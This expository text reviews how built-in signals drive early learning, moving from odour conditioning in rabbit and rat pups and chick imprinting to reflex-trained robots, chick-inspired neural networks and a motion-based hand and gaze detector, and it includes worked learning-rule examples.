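Rabbit pups can also learn that two odours go together before either is paired with the pheromone. Ferreira describes the experiments in *Sensory preconditioning in newborn rabbits*. On the first day, 25 pups smelled fruity and caramel odours together for five minutes, without the pheromone. On the second day, they smelled the fruity odour with the pheromone. On the third day, they searched and grasped in response to both odours, although they had never smelled the caramel odour with the pheromone.

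Timing was essential. Six other pups smelled the two odours a minute apart on the first day, and later responded only to the fruity one. Another six smelled the two together but then got the fruity odour and the pheromone a minute apart, and responded to neither odour. The groups were very small, but in each one, either all the pups responded to an odour or none did.

Pups can also link odours in a chain. Eight pups smelled the fruity odour together with the caramel one, then the caramel one together with a third. After smelling only the fruity odour with the pheromone, the pups responded to all three odours.

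After the conditioning, researchers reminded pups of the fruity odour and then injected them with a drug that blocks the storage of memories. The pups stopped responding to the fruity odour but still responded to the caramel one. The caramel odour had therefore become a trigger in its own right, rather than a reminder of the fruity one.

A newborn links odours that it smells together, whether or not they have anything to do with food. The pheromone, which triggers a reflex, then makes the newborn respond to the whole linked group. This saves time for an animal that meets its mother for only five minutes a day, because it can learn about the smells of the nest while she is away. However, a response learned from one misleading coincidence can also spread to other cues.

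### Rats learn what their mother smells like

The Sanger Institute's *Babies learn the smell of mum* (2012) reports that mouse pups must learn a smell before it can make them suckle. The researchers were looking for a similar pheromone in mice, since scientists had expected other mammals to have one, but found this learned response instead.

Rat pups also learn their mother's smell. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* reviews experiments in which researchers replaced that smell with an arbitrary odour, either by adding the odour to the amniotic fluid a few days before birth or by putting something like peppermint on or near the mother. Learning the smell suits rats because a mother's smell changes with her diet. Milk, warmth and the touch of her grooming are built-in triggers for this learning, and they can make almost any odour attractive.

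In *Rapid and robust olfactory conditioning with milk before suckling experience*, Cheslock (2000) tested pups three to five hours after birth, before they had suckled. The pups smelled lemon while milk flowed into their mouths through a tube. When they smelled lemon again, they attached to an empty nipple and stayed on it as if it gave milk. Pups in the control groups hardly attached.

Neuroscientists have traced much of this learning to the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. Stroking a pup makes these cells release noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, in the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells. If an odour is present then, the bulb's response to it changes and the pup later approaches it. In 2000 Sullivan, Stackenwalt and colleagues found that pairing an odour with a drug that activates the noradrenaline receptors, or with direct stimulation of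 the locus coeruleus, was enough to produce a preference without stroking.

Noradrenaline is therefore a teaching signal in the strict sense. It marks the moment when the pup should learn the odour it is smelling, but carries no information about which odour is the mother's.

### Learning to like a smell that comes with pain

Because the signal is so general, painful events can trigger it too. For about the first nine days of life, a rat pup that smells an odour while receiving a mild electric shock later approaches that odour, whereas an older pup avoids it. The younger pups react to the shock, so they do feel it.

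*Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* attributes the effect to two features of the young brain. The locus coeruleus is unusually active and responds to painful stimulation much as it does to stroking. The amygdala, which older animals need in order to learn to fear a smell, is not yet active enough to produce avoidance.

Avoidance develops gradually from about the tenth day, when the locus coeruleus releases less noradrenaline and pups begin to produce more of the stress hormone corticosterone. According to *Animal Models for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders*, pups aged 10 to 15 days learn to fear a smell paired with something unpleasant, but only when their mother is absent. Moriceau and Sullivan showed in 2006 that her presence at this age keeps corticosterone low, and that pups then still learn to like a smell paired with shock.

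*Early Life Trauma and Attachment* explains this as an adaptation, since a pup will die without its mother and so has to stay attached to her whether she causes it pain or pleasure. Even a good mother may step on her pups as she enters the nest. Nearly all strong stimulation there comes from the mother, so a pup that learns to like whatever it smells during strong stimulation will usually learn to like its mother's smell. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to test whether evolution favoured the system for this reason.

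The same rule fails when the mother is rough or when an experimenter gives the shocks. The pup cannot correct the mistake from experience, because each further shock strengthens its preference. A built-in teacher only has to work in the conditions in which it evolved, and it may fail without any obvious sign when those conditions change.

However, very young rats can learn to avoid some things. Rudy and Cheatle reported in 1977 that two-day-old pups avoided an odour after smelling it just before an injection that made them ill. Pups therefore learn differently from illness than from a shock to the skin. This makes sense in a nest, where an unpleasant touch probably comes from the mother but sickness may come from something the pup has swallowed.

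### Stroking and smell in human newborns

Human newborns can learn a smell in a similar way. In 1991 Sullivan and colleagues gave one-day-old babies ten 30-second presentations of a citrus odour while stroking them. Other babies received only the odour, only the stroking, or the stroking followed by the odour. The next day, only the babies who had received the odour and stroking together turned their heads towards the odour. They did so even when asleep, and did not turn towards an unfamiliar floral odour. The person who scored the videotapes did not know how each baby had been trained.

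The comparison groups show that neither familiarity with the odour nor the calming or rousing effect of being stroked was enough to explain the result. The researchers measured only behaviour, so the experiment cannot show whether noradrenaline is the teaching signal in babies, as it is in rats.

Babies come to prefer their own mother's smell within a week or so of birth. A breastfed baby smells its mother's skin while she holds, strokes and feeds it, and each of these could make the smell attractive. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* cites a study by Schleidt and Genzel in which mothers wore perfume on their breasts and their infants came to prefer it. A baby can therefore learn an artificial smell as its mother's, just as a rat pup can learn peppermint.

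Babies and rats differ from rabbits in what they learn to do. In rabbits, the new odour comes to trigger the response that the pheromone already triggered. Stroking alone does not make a newborn baby turn its head towards citrus, so when a baby learns to do this, the touch has made the odour something to approach rather than simply transferring an old response to a new cue. The rooting reflex is closer to the rabbit's response to the pheromone.

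### What a chick follows

A chick can see and walk within hours of hatching, so it can follow its mother, but it first has to learn what she looks like. In a process called imprinting, a young bird stays close to a conspicuous object that it sees soon after hatching, learns its appearance, and afterwards prefers it to other objects. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him as if he were their parent. If there is no hen, a chick can imprint on a rotating red box.

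Chicks hatch with a preference for some sights over others. Vallortigara and colleagues reported in 2005 that chicks with no visual experience preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking hen over dots that moved in other ways. They were equally interested in dots that moved like a walking cat, so the preference is for the way animals move rather than for hens in particular. In 2010 Rosa-Salva and colleagues found that newly hatched chicks also preferred face-like patterns, even when the alternative had as much detail in its upper half. The debate about whether human newborns prefer faces or only top-heavy patterns is harder to settle, because babies have usually seen faces before anyone can test them.

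These preferences and imprinting depend on partly different brain systems. Horn and McCabe reported in 1984 that damage to one forebrain region left chicks with little preference for a red box they had been exposed to, but chicks with the same damage that had been exposed to a stuffed hen still largely preferred the hen. Researchers usually interpret this to mean that an early preference directs the chick towards something like a hen. A separate learning system then records what that particular hen looks like, so in a farmyard the early preference selects the learning system's training data.

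### Raising chicks with a single object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies how much a chick can learn from very little visual experience. It hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. Computers control what the screens show and record where the chick goes, day and night, for two weeks.

In the experiment that researchers later repeated with neural networks, 35 chicks spent their first week seeing one virtual object on the screens. It turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds, so the chicks never saw it from most sides. In the second week, one screen showed the same object and the other an unfamiliar one, and the computer recorded which the chick spent more time near. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range of angles and from 11 new ones. They did so even when the new view differed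 more, pixel by pixel, from the views they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

The chicks needed to see the object move slowly and smoothly to learn to recognise it. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which chicks formed distorted memories of an object that moved too fast, and failed to recognise an object from new angles if it had moved too jerkily. The chicks also needed to see the object's surfaces. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

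### Networks that see what the chicks saw

Chicks can learn to recognise an object from a single example, which looks like evidence that they hatch with knowledge about objects. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested whether a network without such knowledge could do the same. They used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. These networks usually train on millions of pictures.

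The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a camera around it at the height of a chick's head, turning and tilting it as a chick might. They recorded 80,000 small images, at ten a second, for each version of the chicks' first week. Then they trained transformers by contrastive learning, treating images from the same 300 milliseconds as belonging together. Images taken so close together nearly always show the same object from slightly different angles, so closeness in time takes the place of a label.

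After training, the researchers froze the network and added a simple classifier that used the network's representations to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and tested it on the remaining one. Transformers of every size did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest scored lower than the larger ones. Convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring parts of a picture are related, did slightly better still.

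The 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues measured how much of this came from learning. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. These are the scores of three convolutional networks before and after training:

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

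A large convolutional network can partly solve the task before training because its design already suits pictures of objects. The four-layer network is better evidence of learning because it started close to chance. The networks that used time as a learning signal also tended to succeed and fail at the same angles as the chicks, which makes it more likely that they learned something similar.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers need no more data than newborn brains. They estimate that a visual system takes in about ten images a second, so a chick that is awake half the time would receive about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. Each network in the 2023 study trained on only 80,000 images, but it went through them 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations. The networks may therefore have done more learning on each image than a chick would. A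 chick's brain might also replay what it has seen, but nobody knows how often.

The classifier had another advantage over the chicks because it learned from labelled images of both objects, while the chicks had never seen the unfamiliar object before the test. In 2024 the researchers removed the labels. They trained a second network to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object from the first network's representations, then tested it on both objects. The second network made smaller errors on the familiar object when the first was a convolutional network, and also with three of the four sizes of transformer. The effect was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for the convolutional network.

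These experiments test how a chick learns to recognise an object, but not why it follows one. The researchers programmed the camera's movements instead of letting the networks control them. The networks also needed no preference for faces or for the movements of animals, because the chamber contained only one object. In a farmyard, a learner without such a preference might learn as much about a bucket as about the hen.

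The laboratory has also built artificial chicks that move around the virtual chamber and learn from a reward generated inside the program. They came to prefer the object they were trained with, somewhat as imprinted chicks do, but were far worse than real chicks at recognising objects.

### Shape, colour and movement

Chicks raised with a single object can recognise others by shape, while an untrained transformer groups objects by colour. In a later study of which parts of the chick's experience matter, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025, *Computational origins of shape perception*) trained transformers on simulated views of one such chick's world. All but the smallest came to group new objects by shape.

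When the researchers then showed the images out of order, the transformers did not learn shape. In most cases they learned it only partly when the camera's movement no longer included head turns, or when the camera jumped from place to place instead of moving smoothly. One size of transformer did learn shape in one of these restricted conditions, so the researchers trained ten more copies of it. Four of the ten learned shape, compared with nine out of ten that had seen the full range of movement. Convolutional networks learned shape in almost every condition except the shuffled one, so their built-in assumptions about pictures partly made up for the missing movement.

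Besides movement, the transformers needed artificially altered images. During training, the researchers changed the images by, for example, cropping them, shifting their colours or turning some of them grey. Transformers trained on video from people's head cameras without these changes kept grouping objects by colour. Only the colour changes made a difference. With them, the researchers in effect gave the network a hint to ignore colour, because a network that must treat a red cup and a grey copy of it as the same thing learns that colour is a poor guide.

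They propose that the eye provides this hint naturally. Human colour vision is sharpest in the centre of the gaze and weaker around it, so an object loses colour as the eye moves away. When the researchers passed the videos through a filter with a small coloured centre and grey surroundings, most of the transformers learned shape without any other changes, but they did not when the coloured centre was larger. This may help explain human vision, but it can't explain the chicks' vision, because their eyes have more colour-sensitive cones than rods.

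Other results from the same laboratory suggest that chicks start with some knowledge that experience does not easily change. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind another. After seeing this thousands of times, the chicks still searched where the object had disappeared. A system that learned only from what it saw should have learned to search behind the other screen. The chicks may therefore use general learning to recognise objects and a more fixed mechanism to keep track of them.

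### Whether reflexes are innate

Research on movement during sleep suggests that some reflexes are partly learned. A reflex has to be in place before the learning it helps to explain, but evolution may not have built it in complete.

When something sharp touches an adult rat's skin, the rat pulls that part of its body away. This withdrawal reflex requires each patch of skin to be matched precisely to the right muscles, because a muscle that lifts one patch off a thorn would push another onto it. In their first weeks, rats often move the wrong way.

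Young rats twitch in their sleep. Each twitch moves part of the body and changes the pressure on the skin. If a twitch takes pressure off a patch of skin, the muscle that twitched is the right one to pull that patch away from danger. In 2003 Petersson and colleagues showed in a computer simulation that a simple rule could tune this withdrawal reflex without outside correction, by strengthening or weakening the connections between skin and muscles based on how each twitch changed the pressure. They then changed the touch that young rats felt during twitches, and the rats' reflexes changed as the simulation had predicted.

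This is learning from co-occurrence, with one's own movement as one of the two cues. It also sets up connections that genes alone could not easily specify, because the right ones depend on the exact shape of a body that is still growing. Marques and colleagues extended the idea in 2013 with a simulated six-muscle leg. Random twitches were enough to organise its reflexes, and continued twitching could adjust them when the leg changed.

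Human foetuses begin to move many weeks before birth, and simulations suggest that these movements could have similar effects. In 2010 Mori and Kuniyoshi simulated a foetus in a womb and let touch influence its movements. When its touch sensors were distributed roughly as they are in humans, it developed some movements that real foetuses make, such as bringing a hand to the face. In 2016 Yamada and colleagues built a larger model, with 2.6 million simulated nerve cells. Its cortex learned a better map of the body from movement inside the womb than from movement outside it. Neither simulation can show that real foetuses learn this way, and the second produced a map of the body, not a reflex. The rat experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the experience of living animals.

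Birds can also learn before they hatch. Mallard ducklings prefer a mallard mother's call to a chicken's, even if they have never heard either. Gilbert Gottlieb found that they lost this preference if he prevented them from making or hearing duckling calls in the egg. They needed to hear these calls to recognise their mother's, although the two sound quite different. A response can therefore be present at birth, typical of the species and untaught by any parent, and still depend on experience.

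A learned reflex can still act as a teacher. The withdrawal reflex only has to work before whatever it helps the animal learn next. Reflexes therefore come first only relative to a particular piece of learning. Simpler things come before a learned reflex: muscles that twitch without a stimulus, a body that turns each twitch into a touch, and a rule for changing connections.

Practice cannot produce every reflex, however. A rat can learn which muscle moves which patch of skin by twitching, because that depends only on its own body, but twitching cannot teach a rabbit pup that 2-methylbut-2-enal signals milk. Unless the pup is exposed to the compound before birth, that information has to come from its genes.

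## Robots that learn to act before the reflex does

A rat pulls its paw off a thorn only after the thorn has pricked it. Reflexes are always late in this way, but there is often an earlier warning. A hand can feel the heat of a hot surface before touching it, and a robot with a range finder can detect a wall before hitting it. Bernd Porr and Florentin Wörgötter built robots that learn to respond to the earlier warning, using the reflex as the teaching signal. Their paper *Learning a Forward Model of a Reflex* (2002) describes this as turning a reactive system into a proactive one.

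Once a robot has learned to turn before it reaches a wall, it no longer hits the wall, so it loses the signal that drives its learning. A rabbit pup, by contrast, still responds to the pheromone after it has learned a new odour.

### Two loops

The inner loop is the reflex. A sensor measures how far the robot is from a desired state, such as having nothing pressing on its bumper, and a fixed connection turns this error into a movement that reduces it. A thermostat controls a heater in much the same way.

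The outer loop begins at a different sensor, which detects the same disturbance earlier. This sensor's connections to the motors have adjustable strengths, or weights, which start at zero. The motors receive the sum of the commands from both loops, so the robot at first acts purely by reflex, and the learned response takes over as the weights grow.

Porr and Wörgötter (2003), in *Isotropic Sequence Order Learning*, tested the design on a wheeled robot 16 centimetres across. When one of its three bump sensors touched something, the robot backed away and turned. Two infrared range finders detected obstacles up to 15 centimetres away. The time between detecting a wall and hitting it varied with the robot's path, so the researchers passed each range finder's signal through ten filters, which stretched it over different delays between about 50 and 500 milliseconds. Learning could then favour the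 delays that predicted a collision. The robot learned to avoid obstacles after at most about 20 collisions, and in one recorded run the last collision came after 85 seconds.

### The learning rule worked by hand

The rule in that robot was stable only when learning was slow. Porr and Wörgötter (2006), in *Strongly improved stability and faster convergence of temporal sequence learning*, replaced it with input-correlation learning:

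dw/dt = μ · u · (du₀/dt)

Here w is the weight of the connection from the early sensor to the motors, u is the early signal, and u₀ is the reflex signal. The weight changes in proportion to the early signal times the reflex signal's rate of change, and the learning rate μ scales this change.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall. Its range finder responds, and the filter makes this signal rise and then fade over half a second. Meanwhile the robot hits the wall, and the reflex backs it away. In steps of a tenth of a second, with μ = 1, the first trial might go like this:

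| Step | Early signal u | Reflex signal u₀ | Change in u₀ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The weight rises by 0.5 in total because the early signal was stronger when the bump began than when it ended. If the range finder had responded only after the bump began, the early signal would have been stronger while the bump was fading, and the weight would have fallen. The rule therefore strengthens signals that come before the reflex and weakens those that come after it.

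Now suppose that a weight of 1 makes the robot turn just enough to miss the wall, and that smaller weights soften the bump in proportion. If the early signal follows the same course each time, the next trials go as follows:

| Trial | Weight before | Force of the bump | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | +0.0625 |

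Each trial halves the remaining bump. Once the robot no longer hits the wall, the reflex signal and its rate of change both stay at zero, so the weight stops changing, however strongly the range finder responds. If the robot later started hitting walls again, perhaps because the floor had become slippery, the reflex signal would return and learning would resume.

With μ = 2, the first trial would raise the weight to 1. At a higher rate, the weight would overshoot 1 and the robot would turn more sharply than it needed to. Porr and Wörgötter proved that learning from a single experience is the theoretical limit for their rule too, provided that the reflex is stable and the whole system is roughly linear.

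The 2003 rule used the rate of change of the motor command, whereas the new rule uses the rate of change of the reflex signal. The motor command includes the learned response, so under the 2003 rule the weights could keep growing even when there was no error to correct. In one simulation, a robot learned to drive towards the "food disks" it was supposed to find, but its weights then drifted until they changed sign, and it avoided the disks from then on.

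### From one contact to fifteen

The food-disk task shows that a reflex can also teach approach, as the pheromone does in rabbits. When the side of the simulated robot touched a disk, a reflex turned the robot towards the disk's centre. The disk also gave off a sound, and with the new rule a single contact could be enough for the robot to learn to steer towards the sound from a distance.

A real robot learned more slowly. Its reflex used the bottom line of a camera image, which showed the floor just in front of it, and its early signal came from the top line, which showed the floor further ahead. It needed about ten contacts before it visibly turned towards disks in advance, from about 50 centimetres away. After about 15 contacts it reached 90 per cent of the disks its camera could see. Its motors and camera were noisy, so the reflex signal never quite fell to zero and the weights kept fluctuating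 around their best values.

Porr and Wörgötter compare this with a robot that Sebastian Thrun trained in 1995 by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Thrun's robot began to find its target after about 20 attempts, but took another 80 to reach 90 per cent. The comparison is loose, since the robots and tasks differed and Thrun may have used a lower learning rate.

The same rule taught a mechanical arm to resist a push. The push at first moved the arm about 10 degrees, but after four trials the arm compensated almost completely. The researchers kept the rule's weights steady by ignoring deviations of less than one degree. Another group's paper, *Spatial computing in structured spiking neural networks with a robotic embodiment* (2021), used a different learning method with a similar pairing of sensors. Touch sensors triggered a LEGO robot's built-in response, and sonar supplied the early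 signal. The better the robot had learned the link between the two, the fewer collisions it had in a ten-minute test.

### Deep networks that follow a line

A single layer of weights can learn that a nearby wall predicts a bump, but it can detect only simple patterns in a camera image. So Daryanavard and Porr (*Closed-Loop Deep Learning*, 2020) put a deep network in the outer loop of a robot that follows a line on the floor.

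The camera images had no labels giving the right steering commands, but Daryanavard and Porr showed that the reflex error can replace such labels. In their model, this error is the difference between the right command and the network's command, multiplied by a factor for how steering changes the robot's position, so it is zero exactly when the command is right. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to the output, can then adjust the network as in supervised learning.

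In the simulation, two sensors under the robot measured how far it had strayed from the line, and 16 sensors further forward provided the early signals. The typical (root-mean-square) error was over 0.08 with the reflex alone and about 0.02 or less with learning, at each of five learning rates. The real robot had a camera and a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. It spent most of its time off the line with the reflex alone. With learning, its error fell sharply within the first 1,500 steps, and it then kept to the line. The network also learned to steer harder when the line appeared near the edge of the image. However, the reflex was an easy baseline to beat because it did not use the camera.

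The next two studies compared new learning rules with the 2020 method. Backpropagation passes an error back through a network, multiplying it at each layer by the slope of the neurons' response curve. For the S-shaped logistic curve, this slope is at most one quarter, so ten layers can shrink the error about a millionfold unless large weights compensate. The early layers then hardly learn.

*Sign and relevance learning* (Daryanavard and Porr, 2022) avoids this by passing back only the sign of the error, which determines whether each weight should rise or fall. The reflex error, which every layer receives directly, sets the size of the change. *Prime and Modulate Learning* (Daryanavard and Porr, 2023) keeps the sign but uses two other cues to set the size of the change: whether the robot is moving further from the line, and the angle at which the line appears ahead. Like noradrenaline in rat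 pups, these cues affect how much the learner changes but not in which direction.

Both studies used a small robot with six light sensors underneath, a camera and a network with ten hidden layers. These are the times the robot took to reach a low average error in individual runs:

| New rule | Learning rate | Ordinary backpropagation | New rule's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and relevance | Lowest tested | 333 seconds | 42 seconds |
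| Sign and relevance | Highest tested | 32 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Prime and modulate | Lowest tested | 266 seconds | 23 seconds |

Repeated runs showed the same pattern. The two studies defined success differently, so their times cannot be compared. The 12 seconds in the second row is also the earliest time at which the researchers checked for success. In that run the error spiked once, at five seconds, and the robot then stayed on the line.

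The largest gaps between Daryanavard and Porr's sign rule and ordinary backpropagation come from low learning rates, which suit neither method. At the best rate they found for each in simulation, the sign rule needed 37 steps and backpropagation needed 288. In a network with the same number of neurons in every hidden layer, they needed 15 and 64 steps. With no hidden layers, the two methods are identical. In a network that narrowed towards the output, backpropagation failed with more than 12 hidden layers, while the sign rule still worked with 20.

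So the sign rule does help in deep networks of this kind. However, most deep networks now use response curves that do not flatten out in the same way, and neither study included such a network in its comparison. It is also unclear whether following a line requires ten hidden layers. The experiments are better evidence that a reflex can train a deep network within seconds than that these rules are the best way to do it.

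### A reflex error and a reward

Reflexes can teach quickly because their errors contain more information than a reward does. Suppose a robot following a line is 2 centimetres to the left of it. Its reflex error is +2, which indicates that it should steer right and roughly how hard. A reward might instead be minus the square of the distance, which is −4 whether the robot is 2 centimetres to the left or to the right. To learn from this reward, the robot has to try different movements and compare the scores. If the reward comes only at the end of the track, the robot also has to work out which movements affected it.

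Many reinforcement-learning systems calculate a signed error. In temporal-difference learning, which Porr and Wörgötter compare with their own method, the learner predicts how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 5, then receives 1 and predicts 3 more, its error is 1 + 3 − 5 = −1. The minus sign means things went worse than expected, but it does not show whether the robot should have steered left or right.

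The sign of a reflex error is useful only because the reflex already links it to the right movement. *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control* (2020) criticizes both of Porr and Wörgötter's rules because learning fails unless the reflex connects the right inputs to the right outputs. If someone swapped the robot's motor wires, the reflex would steer it away from the line, and learning would not correct the mistake.

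Rewards can train a system even when nobody knows the right movement. A chess program can learn from winning and losing, but no reflex could measure how far each move is from the correct one. Daryanavard and Porr accept that their method, which builds on simple reflexes, cannot produce sophisticated planning. They suggest combining it with reinforcement learning, which would plan the movements for their faster method to carry out.

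After the line-following experiments, Daryanavard's doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Predictive Artificial Intelligence* (2024), extended the approach to signal processing, where the system's output does not change its later inputs. Some recent robotics research uses prediction errors instead of a reflex. In *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), robots learned to imitate recorded actions and to predict what would happen next, and the prediction errors helped train the part of the network that chooses actions. Compared with imitation alone, this raised success on five real-world tasks by 13 percentage points for one type of model and 17 for another. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes a similar predictor that learns from the result of each action, so that a robot could adjust to a stiff lock within one attempt.

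A robot can compute a prediction error for anything it does, without anyone defining a desired state. But the error does not show whether the result was good or bad, so the robot still needs recorded actions, a reward or a reflex to give it a goal.

### What the designer supplies

Porr and Wörgötter argue that a reward is a judgement from outside, like a teacher's, while a robot with a reflex learns only from the effects of its own actions. That is true while the robot is running, but its designers have already decided that bumps are bad or that the robot should be on the line, and have chosen an early sensor that can predict the error. In the line-following robots, they also gave the network the difference between matching regions on the left and right of the camera image. This input is zero when the line ahead is straight, and its sign shows the direction of a bend.

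The 2003 rule treats all inputs alike, so in principle a learned response could later serve as the reflex that teaches another. Under the 2006 rule, only the signal that the designer chose as the reflex can drive learning, which makes learning faster and more stable but removes this flexibility.

A robot that only removes errors may also stop exploring. In some runs, the 2003 robot learned to stop in front of an obstacle or rock gently back and forth there. Porr and Wörgötter point out that this fully meets the goal of avoiding collisions. But a robot that has stopped learns nothing about the rest of the room, whereas an infant keeps looking at things and handling them even when nothing is wrong.

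*Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter, 2021) describes an attempt to get from a reflex to something like a concept. The program received pictures of coloured shapes and had a built-in reflex to "run" from anything that loomed towards it. Because big shapes came before looming, the program learned through the input-correlation rule to run as soon as it detected one. Yellow shapes on the left were nearly always big in the training pictures, and the program learned this link through other rules, which strengthen connections between things that are active together.

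The researchers then showed the program small and medium yellow shapes on the left, to represent a partly hidden tiger. The program failed to run from 88 per cent of them before it used the learned link, and from 14 per cent afterwards. Using the link raised its error rate on ordinary pictures from close to zero to about 2 per cent.

The reflex made size relevant to the program, and co-occurrence connected size with colour and position. But neither taught the program to detect these features. It got them from a vision network that the researchers had already trained on 24,300 pictures, each labelled for size, shape and colour.

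## A motion detector that teaches a model to find hands and gaze

Some built-in signals, unlike the reflex in Tamosiunaite and colleagues' program, can teach a system to detect something new. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (2012), Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a model that learns to find hands in video and then to estimate where people are looking. The model starts with a detector for one kind of movement and gets no labels for hands or gaze direction.

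Hands show an infant what people are doing, but they are hard to recognise because they change shape constantly and take up little of the picture. Harari's doctoral thesis from the same project, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2012), quotes computer scientists who called finding body parts "arguably the most difficult recognition problem in computer vision". A system that learns whatever is common or conspicuous may never single out hands.

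### Detecting a mover event

In a "mover" event, a moving region of the image touches a still one and makes it move or change. A hand picking up a toy bear is a typical case. The program divides each frame of the video into cells of 30 by 30 pixels, and it registers a mover event when one cell goes through this sequence:

1. The cell is stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion enters the cell and then leaves it within a second.
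3. The cell is stable again for at least two seconds.
4. The cell looks different from before.

When a hand takes the bear, the cell first shows the bear, then movement in and out, then bare table. A person who walks past also causes movement in and out, but afterwards the cell looks the same as before. Leaves in a breeze keep the cell from becoming stable.

To measure motion, the program estimates where each pixel has moved since the last frame and finds the pixels that have crossed the cell's border. To measure stability, it compares each frame with a running average, which is 0.3 times the current frame plus 0.7 times the previous average. If a pixel's brightness jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, it differs from the average by 0.42 in that frame, 0.29 in the next and 0.21 in the one after. The cell counts as stable only when these differences have stayed small for two seconds. The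 final comparison uses edges instead of brightness, so a passing cloud does not count as a change.

None of these steps requires an object's outline or any information about hands. They pick out hands because few other things enter a place, change it and leave.

The detector makes many mistakes. Harari tested it on 15 minutes of video in which three actors handled objects on a table and other objects moved without visible help. It found 116 of the 128 times an actor picked something up or put it down, but it also gave 124 false alarms. Of these, 73 came from other movements of the actor's body and 44 from objects moving by themselves. Some of those objects had hit another object and moved it, which fits the definition of a mover event without involving a hand.

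### From moving patches to hands

The program cuts out a 90-by-90-pixel patch around each event and tracks it for up to two seconds, which adds pictures of the same hand in other positions. In Harari's test, only 93 of the 178 tracks began with a hand, but those tracks supplied two-thirds of the pictures because they lasted longer.

Ullman and colleagues then trained a standard classifier on 2,500 of these patches, with 2,500 patches from the surrounding areas as examples of non-hands. About a third of the patches labelled as hands showed something else, but 97 per cent of the classifier's most confident detections were correct, probably because the hands resembled one another more than the mislabelled patches did. These detections included only 2 per cent of all the hands in the test videos, because the classifier had learned mainly from hands grasping things.

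To find more hands, the researchers added a second classifier that uses the rest of the body. It learns chains of visual features that lead from the face, through the shoulder and arm, to the hand. If someone makes a V-sign with their arm in a familiar position, the body classifier can find the hand even though it looks unlike a grasping hand. The appearance classifier can then learn the V-sign from that example. Later, it can recognise a V-sign at the end of an arm in an unfamiliar position, which gives the body classifier a new posture to learn. Blum and Mitchell used the same method, called co-training, on web pages, but they started with 12 labelled pages instead of mover events.

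The two classifiers trained on eight videos, each about a minute long, of actors moving their hands freely. Over three rounds, they used the top 2, 10 and then 20 per cent of the existing detections as new examples. Harari set the threshold so that 90 per cent of detections were correct, and measured how much of the area where hands appeared they covered. Coverage rose from 22 per cent at the start to 55 per cent after one round and 81 per cent after three. By then the system performed nearly as well as one trained on hands that people had marked. Without tracking or without the body classifier, it hardly improved after the first round.

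The researchers always tested the system on a video it had not trained on. But the eight videos showed only four actors, so most of the test actors had probably also appeared in the training videos.

### Whether other cues would do as well

The researchers also used each of several other cues to select 2,500 candidate patches and counted how many contained hands. The main video showed people walking past a table and occasionally moving things on it.

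| Cue | Candidates that were hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events, with tracking | 64.7% |
| Corners that change suddenly over time | 38.1% |
| Fastest motion | 16.8% |
| Image fragments typical of people | 1.8% |
| Regions that stand out from their surroundings | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain any object | 0.2% |

The published comparison omits the figure for changing corners, which appears in Harari's thesis, so the gap between mover events and the next best cue looks larger than it was. The test of general motion was also harder than most of the others, because half of its candidates came from a second video in which people only walked. Even if all of those were wrong, hands made up at most 34 per cent of the candidates from the first video. The mover detector found no events in the second video, so that video added neither hands nor mistakes to its results.

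An infant could also learn about hands by watching its own. To test this, the researchers placed a camera beside the heads of two adults and trained a classifier on their moving hands. This classifier was about 15 per cent correct on freely moving hands, at the setting where the mover-trained classifier was 97 per cent correct. It never exceeded 5 per cent on hands handling objects.

This is good evidence that learning from pictures of one's own hands does not transfer easily to recognizing other people's, which appear from the opposite side. It is weaker evidence about infants, who can match the sight of their hands moving with the feeling of it, which the classifier could not do.

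### From hands to gaze

People usually look at an object as they reach for it. *Keeping it real* describes a study by Land and Hayhoe in which people making tea or sandwiches usually looked at the next object before their hands began to move towards it. A mover event is therefore a good clue to where the person nearby was looking.

When the program detects a mover event, it finds the person's face as the event begins and measures the direction from the centre of the face to the cell where the event occurred. It stores this direction with a description of the face based on the strengths and directions of its edges. To predict where a new person is looking, it finds the ten most similar stored faces and averages the directions stored with them, giving more weight to the closest matches. If those people were all reaching for something down and to the left, it predicts that the new person is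 looking down and to the left.

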